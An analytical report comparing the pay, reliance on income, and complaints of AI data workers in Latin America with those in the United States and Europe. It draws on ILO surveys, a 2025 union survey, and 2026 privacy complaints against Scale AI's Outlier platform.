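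Worldwide, 32% of the ILO's respondents said microtasks were their main source of income. But when Berg and colleagues asked about other work, 48% said they had none, and another 8% earned less from their other job than from microtasks. By that measure, microtasks were the main source of personal income for 56%. The two figures may differ because some people with no other job live mostly on a partner's wages.

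The definition behind Brazil's 34% is unclear. The figure is close to the ILO's 32% if it counts workers whose main income is from data work, but well below the ILO's 48% if it counts those with no other paid work.

For people who called microtasks their main income, the work supplied on average 59% of household income, and partners or other relatives supplied another 22%. In Latin America, 23% of respondents lived in households whose income did not cover basic needs, compared with about 17% in North America and about 17% in Europe and Central Asia. The sample included so few Latin Americans that this difference of 6 percentage points could be due to chance.

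### Why did Latin Americans earn less per hour?

The evidence is strongest for restrictions by country. Many people in developing countries complained to the ILO team that the best-paid tasks went to Americans. A Jamaican worker on Microworkers said it was hard to get work "if you're not in the US". Platforms can also restrict who joins. In 2012, Amazon limited new Mechanical Turk accounts for people outside the United States.

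The clearest measurement compares Indians with Americans, because Mechanical Turk had enough Indian workers for the comparison. In 2017, the average American on the platform earned 2.6 times as much per hour as the average Indian. When Berg and colleagues compared workers with similar education, experience, working hours and other characteristics, the Americans earned 4.7 times as much. When they also accounted for the main type of task, the ratio fell only to 4.6.

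Americans therefore seem to have earned more mainly because they were paid more for the same kinds of work, though this comparison uses only four broad categories. Country restrictions would produce this pattern, since a $2 survey for Americans and a 20-cent survey open to everyone both count as surveys. Some restrictions have an innocent purpose. For example, a researcher studying American voters needs Americans to answer.

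O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro (2021), in *Crowdwork for Young People*, tested whether microtasks have a single world price, using answers to the ILO's 2015 survey from 999 workers in 47 countries. Americans averaged $5.09 an hour and everyone else $1.95, counting unpaid time. After accounting for Americans' advantage on Mechanical Turk, the researchers found no link between workers' hourly pay and the average wage in their country. They conclude that microtasks have a single world price, except for American workers on Mechanical Turk.

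The data are too limited to establish this. Only ten Americans in the 2015 survey answered on CrowdFlower, the other platform, so it is unclear whether Americans also earned more there. The original sample included only 63 people in Latin America and the Caribbean, so a real difference between, for example, Brazilians and Italians could easily go unnoticed.

If the finding is broadly right, it counts against the idea that Latin Americans earned less because they accepted lower rates. If that were the reason, people in poor countries would have earned less than people in rich countries on the same open tasks. But outside the United States, workers in countries where a dollar bought the most earned an average of $2.30 an hour, while those in countries where it bought the least earned $1.14. This doesn't mean that living somewhere cheap raised pay, because many workers in the higher-paid group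 were probably Indians on Mechanical Turk, which paid better than CrowdFlower.

Workers who accept low rates may still average less per hour because they keep working after the better-paid tasks run out. Suppose two people can each find 10 hours of work a week at $3 an hour and unlimited work at $1. One stops after 10 hours, having earned $30, or $3 an hour. The other needs the money and works another 30 hours, earning $60 in total, or $1.50 an hour.

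O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro found that people who worked longer hours earned less per hour. Outside the United States, those who worked less than 15 hours a week averaged $3.11 an hour, and those who worked more than 30 averaged $1.06. The paper states that full-time workers earned about a third as much per hour as part-time workers with similar characteristics, but that figure comes from misreading the results of its model, which uses the logarithm of pay. Converted correctly, the results imply that someone who worked 40 hours earned roughly 30% less per hour than someone who worked 20.

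The data may overstate how much hourly pay falls as hours rise. The researchers calculated hourly pay by dividing weekly pay by reported hours, so anyone who overstates their hours appears to work longer for less. Longer hours probably do lower hourly pay, since well-paid tasks are scarce, and this would affect Venezuelans more than most. But it cannot explain why Americans on Mechanical Turk combined long hours with the highest pay.

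**Competition among workers** is a weaker explanation on its own. Tasks were scarce everywhere. Of the ILO's respondents, 88% wanted more microtask work, including 80% in North America and 91% in Europe and Central Asia. If everyone competed for the same tasks, the surplus of workers would lower pay for Americans and Venezuelans alike. Competition creates a regional gap only if some tasks are closed to part of the world. A million new workers in Asia and Latin America would then lower pay for open tasks but not for tasks reserved for Americans.

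*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Clickworker passed 2 million registered workers during the pandemic and had 4.5 million when the paper was written. Most registered users of such platforms probably do little or no work, but many could compete for a well-paid task if one appeared. The study also reports that Venezuelans struggled to find enough work even though they accepted very low pay, because so many other Venezuelans and people in other poor countries did the same.

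In the 2015 survey, native English speakers earned about 9% more than other workers, but the difference could be due to chance. Everyone surveyed could read English well enough to answer the questions, so the result doesn't cover people who could not.

People who speak a rich country's language do not necessarily earn that country's wages. France had 23 data-work platforms in 2019, more than half of them French, and they offered tasks that required knowledge of the language and culture. But French companies also send work to Madagascar, where many people speak French and wages are much lower. The same could happen with Spanish-language work, since a client in Madrid can offer it to people in Caracas.

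Poor equipment also limits which tasks some workers can do. Venezuelans told the four-country team about old computers, slow internet connections and frequent power cuts, which also caused mistakes and put their pay at risk. These problems could lower hourly earnings even if clients treated every country equally, but none of these studies measures the size of the effect.

### What adjusting for local prices changes

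A dollar usually buys more in Brazil than in the United States, so economists convert earnings at purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which the same money buys the same goods in both countries. If Brazilian prices were half of American ones, $1.35 in Brazil would buy as much as $2.70 in the United States. Brazilian prices would have to be about 29% of American ones for $1.35 to match the North American average of $4.70.

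Adjusting for local prices can change which country's workers appear better paid. Indians on Mechanical Turk averaged $2.53 an hour in 2017, which bought as much in India as $8.38 did in the United States. By that measure, their average pay was 1.3 times that of Americans, but the medians were almost equal, and Americans earned 36% more than Indians with similar characteristics who did similar tasks.

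Berg and colleagues publish no such calculation for Latin America. For Argentina and Venezuela, the result would depend heavily on the exchange rate used. Using Argentina's parallel rate instead of the official one would roughly double the 2022 result. In Venezuela, prices and exchange rates changed so fast that an annual average could be badly wrong for the week a worker was paid. The CrowdFlower researchers left Venezuela out of their country income groups for a similar reason.

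Relative to the legal minimum wage where they lived, Brazilians did no worse than Americans and probably better than Germans. In 2023, Brazilians earned about their country's minimum wage after allowing for unpaid time. In 2017, 64% of Americans on Mechanical Turk earned less than the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, and the median was $5.63, or 78% of that minimum. On Clickworker, where Germans were the largest group of respondents, only 7% of respondents earned $9 an hour or more, roughly the German minimum wage at the time.

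Microtasks could compare even better with local jobs in Venezuela. A worker on Microworkers told the ILO team in 2017 that their father, an oil engineer, and mother, a teacher, together made about $85 a month. At the platform's average rate, including unpaid time, earning $85 would take about 40 hours. At the median rate of $1.01 an hour, it would take 84 hours, or about half a full-time month.

In the 2017 survey, 22% of Latin Americans said their main reason for doing microtasks was that the pay was better than in other available jobs. Only 9% of Indians on Mechanical Turk gave this reason, and workers elsewhere rarely did. For North Americans and western Europeans, full-time microtask work made little financial sense. O'Higgins and Pinedo Caro calculate that it would have paid less than a quarter of the average salary in the richest countries of the European Union.

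Local prices matter when asking how well a worker can live, but not when asking whether a client pays a Brazilian less than an American for drawing the same box, because the box is worth the same to the client. Even in a country where prices are generally low, a worker who has to replace a laptop may pay as much as an American would.

### Why the later figures do not continue the earlier ones

Put side by side, the figures for main income seem to show a steep rise:

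| Workers and date | Income the question covered | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdFlower, late 2016 | CrowdFlower only | 11.1% | 29% |
| CrowdFlower, mid-2017 | CrowdFlower only | 15.9% | 41.5% |
| Three-country questionnaire, 2020–22 in Venezuela and 2023 in Brazil | Data work on any platform | 34% | 75% |

The first two rows can be compared fairly because the researchers used the same question, platform and method. The third row can't be compared fairly with them because its question covered data work as a whole, while the 2017 question covered only CrowdFlower. Suppose someone earned $30 on each of three platforms, including CrowdFlower, and $50 from a market stall. They would have answered no in 2017, because CrowdFlower brought in less than the stall, but yes to the question about all data work, which brought in $90.

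The respondents also differed between surveys. In 2016 and 2017, more than 60% of the Brazilians on CrowdFlower were men, and all of them answered in English. In 2023, 64% of those on Microworkers were women who answered in Portuguese. Reliance may well have grown in both countries, particularly in Venezuela, but these surveys cannot show by how much.

Pay figures are also hard to compare. The ILO's later survey of Latin America found a median of $2.57 an hour in 2023–24, while the worldwide median in 2017 was $2.16. But the later survey also covered programmers and designers, so microtask workers' pay could have fallen while the published median rose.

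*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2024, gives data workers' average pay as $3.30 an hour, citing a 2021 ILO report. This is almost certainly the 2017 average of $3.31, rounded, so it is not evidence that pay held steady for several years.

Repeated surveys of one platform can mislead when its workforce changes. On CrowdFlower, average hourly pay, counting unpaid time, barely changed between the ILO's surveys of 2015 and 2017 ($1.92 and $1.95), while average working time rose by 12.5 hours a week. Latin Americans' share of respondents also rose from 18% to 33%, mostly because more Venezuelans and Brazilians took part. Average working time may have risen because the same people worked more, or because people who already worked long hours had become a larger share of the sample.

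## Complaints compared with the United States and Europe

Tubaro and colleagues argue that Brazilian data workers raise two problems that earlier studies in the United States and Europe missed: new tasks appear according to foreign clients' time zones, and workers have little contact with others who speak their language. But workers in richer countries describe similar problems. An American on Mechanical Turk sometimes started work at 3 a.m. to catch good tasks, and French workers felt alone. Complaints about English, currency exchange and tasks closed to certain countries depend more on where a worker lives.

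### A union survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy organisation TechEquity, gives detailed American figures. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks.

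People who are angry about their job are probably more likely to answer such a survey than those who are content, so the percentages may overstate how common the problems are. The union was also campaigning for better pay at GlobalLogic, one of the respondents' most common employers.

About 81% of respondents were employees, not microtask workers. Many worked at companies such as TELUS and GlobalLogic, where people rate search results and chatbot answers for Google. The other 19% were independent contractors, like the workers on Microworkers or Appen. A few respondents worked on Mechanical Turk, Prolific or Appen, but the published results do not separate them from the rest.

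The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. That is more than eight times the Brazilian average of $1.80 an hour, although the $15 figure is a median rather than an average and mostly describes people with employment contracts. Even so, a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, mainly for food and healthcare, and 22% had experienced homelessness because they could not afford housing.

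Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. A worker who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits three more without pay earns an average of $13.59 an hour. With eight unpaid hours, the average falls to $11.76. Both are well above the federal minimum of $7.25, but some states set a much higher minimum. Kirn Gill II, who rated search results for TELUS in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. At that wage, about half an hour of unpaid waiting in a 29-hour week would bring a worker's average below the state minimum.

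Employment contracts gave some protection against unpaid training. Among contractors, 56% trained without pay, compared with 10% of full-time employees. The published figure for employees in general is 25%, but the overall figure of 26% makes sense only if the 25% refers to part-time employees. Unpaid qualification tests were more common than unpaid training, affecting 53% of all respondents.

Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear how they would be judged. Many also had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A TELUS worker described getting five minutes' pay for checking a YouTube video, even if the check took ten minutes.

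Nearly a third of the workers (31%) had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost three months of work over an alleged breach of community guidelines. Support sent what looked like an automated reply, and a manager the worker happened to know eventually restored the account. The worker concluded that software had generated the accusation and nobody had checked it. The case closely resembles what happened to Oskarina Fuentes at Appen.

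Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could refuse or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. A TELUS worker who had seen videos of people dying pointed out that refusing could also mean having no work. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. Another 22% had access to online therapy, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive material.

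The published survey has some inconsistent figures, but they don't change the main findings. It gives the share of contractors as 19% in one place and 23% in another, and it describes the 31% who faced suspension as "nearly a quarter".

### Europeans on Outlier

The European study, *Surveillance at Scale*, covers freelancers whose work is closer to that of Brazilian and Venezuelan platform workers. They worked on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for chatbot training, and earned money only when they could get tasks. The research programme DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works published the study on October 15, 2026. DiPLab's co-founder Antonio Casilli also co-wrote the three-country comparison.

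*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and monitored"), Carrer's 2026 article for the Italian investigative site IrpiMedia, describes a study based on 35 interviews with workers in European countries, most of whom had degrees. They earned an average of about €1,200 a month, 30% less than the local cost of living, which implies living costs of roughly €1,700.

Outlier released tasks in batches that several workers could see at once, and whoever clicked first got the task. Workers didn't know when the next batch would come, and they weren't paid for waiting. Tasks usually had a time limit of around 20 minutes, and workers who exceeded it received half the pay.

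Exceeding a task's time limit can greatly reduce hourly pay. Interviewees remembered recruitment adverts that promised up to $30 or $40 an hour. If a 20-minute task pays $10, the rate is $30 an hour, but a worker who takes 25 minutes and gets only $5 earns $12 an hour. An American Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that on some projects, a task that ran past its limit expired and paid nothing.

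An average from 35 people is weak evidence of what Europeans earn on a platform with more than 900,000 freelancers worldwide. The interviews are better evidence of how the work is run, since workers would notice if batches of tasks appeared without warning or their pay was cut in half.

The study also identified 16 tools that tracked what workers did. On October 27, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. All five accuse Scale AI of placing trackers on workers' devices, making workers go through repeated biometric identity checks, and leaving their requests for their own data unanswered (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). DiPLab and Reversing.Works, whose research helped to build the case, supported the complaints.

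EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch complainant recorded a computer's network traffic on May 22, 2026, and found connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. It also reports the French complaint's allegation that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), Reuters reported DiPLab's finding that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session.

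Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it disclosed its practices and required workers' consent. It told Reuters it used its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson also described a separate tool that workers switched on themselves, which recorded time and screen activity on some projects. By late October, no regulator had ruled on the complaints.

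The network recording is stronger evidence of trackers than the interviews are, because other people can repeat the test. It does not show whether workers gave valid consent. Regulators will have to decide whether consent is valid when a worker may have clicked "agree" to keep a job they need.

Platforms and workers in Latin America disagreed about hours despite close monitoring. Venezuelan workers said that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, recorded fewer hours than they had worked. Detailed logs could help settle such disputes, but only if workers could see them, and the European complainants say they could not get their data.

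### France, Madagascar and Venezuela

*Where does AI come from?* compares data workers in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, whose working arrangements are very different. The French evidence comes from the survey of platform workers that began in 2018. In Madagascar, the researchers used 294 questionnaires, interviewed 180 workers and visited four companies. The Venezuelan evidence is part of a Spanish-language study with 2,428 questionnaires. The researchers warn against strict comparisons because the methods differed so much, so the study is more useful for explaining complaints than for measuring how common they are.

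French workers did tasks at home, often without contact with clients or other workers. They felt alone and had few chances to learn from one another. Most had another job and did not much want to spend time organising. Some could hardly have known whom to complain to. One checked a voice assistant's answers for an American company through a Chinese platform, which had advertised the job on a Japanese website. A Spanish company recruited the workers and an Italian one managed the daily work.

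In Madagascar, many data workers had employment contracts, steadier pay and an office where they saw colleagues and managers every day. They were less isolated but still had little security. Contracts were often short, companies paid late, offices were crowded and wages rose more slowly than prices. In the American survey, most respondents were also employees, and many still waited for tasks without pay.

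One platform temporarily gave Venezuelans access to only 10% of the tasks in international projects, a restriction the researchers did not find elsewhere in Latin America. The platform wanted to diversify its workforce and limit what it considered unsatisfactory work from Venezuela.

Limiting Venezuelans to 10% of a project's tasks can be severe on a platform where many workers are Venezuelan. On some data-work platforms, Venezuelans have made up nearly 75% of the workforce, according to research cited by Tubaro and colleagues. If 750 Venezuelans and 250 other people shared a project of 10,000 tasks, the quota would leave 1,000 tasks for the Venezuelans, or about 1.3 each, and 9,000 for everyone else, or 36 each.

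The wish for diversity is reasonable for some projects. A company that wants to recognise Spanish speech from many countries does not want three quarters of its recordings to come from one of them. The quality argument is weaker, because the researchers attribute the mistakes mainly to power cuts, slow internet and old computers. Under the quota, Venezuelans had to submit their work before the few available tasks ran out, so people with the worst connections were the most likely to miss out. This pressure to work quickly may well lead to more mistakes.

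Many of the Venezuelans interviewed also believed that they earned less than people in countries such as Colombia for the same tasks, but the study includes no matched pay rates to confirm this. The quota is good evidence that a platform used a country's reputation to keep workers out of tasks, but the claim that it led to lower pay for the same task rests mostly on the workers' own belief.

European AI companies said they needed stable contracts in Madagascar because they wanted better data. Concern about quality led to more secure jobs for Malagasy workers but fewer tasks for Venezuelans. The type of work probably explains part of this difference, since companies used offices for confidential or complicated work and open platforms for large numbers of simple tasks.

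### Had earlier studies missed night work and isolation?

Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk from Michigan, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that good jobs sometimes appeared in the middle of the night, so workers left their computers on and started at 3 a.m. She said the fear of missing out was mentally exhausting. A Brazilian worker on the same platform described almost the same fear in 2019.

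Pawloski's interview shows that living in the same country as the platform and many of its clients does not guarantee convenient hours. The interview dates from 2025, the year Tubaro and colleagues published their comparison, so it is not evidence that earlier researchers had already found the problem.

Her account fits the idea that platforms release new tasks at midnight in California, which is 3 a.m. in most of Michigan. But that is also usually 9 a.m. in Germany, and one worker's memory is not enough to tell whether the tasks were timed to midnight in California or to the start of the German workday.

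The link to foreign office hours is more convincing for some Venezuelans. Tubaro and colleagues report that many start very early to match their clients' working day. When it is 9 a.m. in Germany, it is 3 or 4 a.m. in Caracas, depending on the season. But 9 a.m. in New York is 9 or 10 a.m. in Caracas, so working for New York clients would not require an early start.

The claim that earlier studies missed the problem is harder to defend for isolation. Some of the same researchers had found isolation among workers in France, in fieldwork that began more than four years before the Brazilian questionnaire. Those workers used a platform open only to people in France, with mostly French clients, and felt alone even though they shared a language with almost everyone involved.

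A shortage of Portuguese speakers was probably not the main reason for Brazilian workers' isolation, because Brazilians had Facebook groups with thousands of members and most questionnaire respondents did not join any group. Tubaro and colleagues may still be right that a lack of contact in their own language makes Brazilians' tiredness worse, since a Portuguese speaker stuck on an English-language task will get more help from another Portuguese speaker than from an English-language forum.

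Venezuelans were the most likely of the workers in the Latin American sample to talk to other data workers and join online groups, and they founded many of the groups that other Spanish speakers used. Because they depended on the work, they had more to gain from sharing advice than a French worker earning a little extra after a day job.

### Which complaints appear where

The table compares complaints in the studies and reports on each region. "Reported" means workers described the problem to researchers or journalists, even if only a few did. "Asked, not found" would mean researchers asked about a problem and workers did not have it. "Not asked" means either that nobody asked about the problem or that nobody published the answers, since the two are usually impossible to tell apart.

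| Complaint | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting or too few tasks | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Rejection or suspension without a clear reason | Not asked | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not asked |
| Unclear rules for getting tasks or judging work | Not asked | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Repetitive tasks | Not asked | Reported | Not asked | Reported | Not asked |
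| Violent or sexual material | Not asked | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not asked |
| Tasks at night or very early | Not asked | Reported | Reported | Reported by one worker | Not asked |
| Isolation from other workers | Reported for the region | Reported | Asked, less common | Not asked | Reported |
| Difficulty working in English | Not asked | Reported | Reported | Not asked | Not asked |
| Cost of converting pay | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not asked | Not asked |
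| Limits on tasks by country | Not asked | Not asked | Reported | Not asked | Not asked |
| Monitoring or identity checks | Not asked | Not asked | Reported | Reported | Reported |

No cell is a clear case of "asked, not found". The closest is isolation in Venezuela, which researchers asked about and found to be less common than in neighbouring countries. The evidence can therefore show that a complaint exists in several places, but not that it is unique to one. For example, researchers would have to ask American and European workers the same question about their hours to establish that night work is a special burden for Brazilians.

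### Complaints that workers share

Waiting for tasks is the most widespread complaint, shared by employees in the United States, freelancers in Europe and pieceworkers in Latin America. Companies want enough people on hand to finish a large batch quickly, and keeping extra workers available costs them little if they do not pay for waiting time.

Workers in both Brazil and the United States object to rejections because they cannot improve if nobody tells them what they did wrong. Pawloski said that platforms justify their silence as a defence against scammers, but she thought it unfair to punish honest workers for what dishonest ones do. Cheating is a real problem for platforms, as shown by the law student in Brazil who tried tests in languages she did not speak, but it does not explain why an honest worker should wait three months for somebody to look at an appeal.

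Repetition also bothers people with better contracts. An American who checked facts for Google projects had five minutes per task and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge". Tubaro and colleagues count repetitive tasks among the grievances researchers already knew about.

American data workers face broadly similar problems with waiting, suspensions and unclear rules to those in poorer countries. But their median pay of $15 an hour is far more than Brazilians or Venezuelans earned from microtasks, even after allowing for higher American prices. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's conclusion from their survey that conditions are similar is therefore misleading about pay.

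Some American workers also had better ways to get complaints resolved. With the union's support, people who rated Google search results won a raise in 2023 from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, Accenture workers who write help pages for Google negotiated a contract that banned software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements, the kind of tracking noyb alleges on Outlier. Appen's workers in Brazil, by contrast, had to give up the right to bring collective claims.

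### Complaints that depend on place

Unfamiliar tasks and changing instructions are a problem for native English speakers too, but they are harder for workers who know little English. In the American survey, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they received tasks they had not been trained for. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession. A Venezuelan with little English has to use a translation tool to understand such changes or wait for somebody in a group to explain them.

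The cost of turning pay into spendable money is more specific to Latin America. Americans normally earn the currency they spend, and the problem does not appear in the available European evidence. In Argentina, a worker who used a bank in 2022 could lose about half the value of a payment, and Brazilians on Mechanical Turk had to sell gift card codes. A platform could reduce this cost without raising its rates by offering cheaper payment methods, but it could not remove a government's exchange controls.

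When platforms limit work or pay by country, people may pay for accounts registered elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups where people try to buy and sell European accounts for AI training work, including what appear to be Outlier accounts. Some buyers may only want to replace an account they have lost, but a European account is worth extra money only if it gives access to work or pay that the buyer could not get at home. Some Venezuelans used VPNs for the same reason.

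The trade in verified accounts may also help explain the identity checks that European workers object to. A check at registration does not show who is using an account after it has been sold, so platforms have a reason to ask for another selfie. Better access for Venezuelans and Brazilians would reduce demand for European accounts, but platforms would still have to deal with people who buy an account after being banned.
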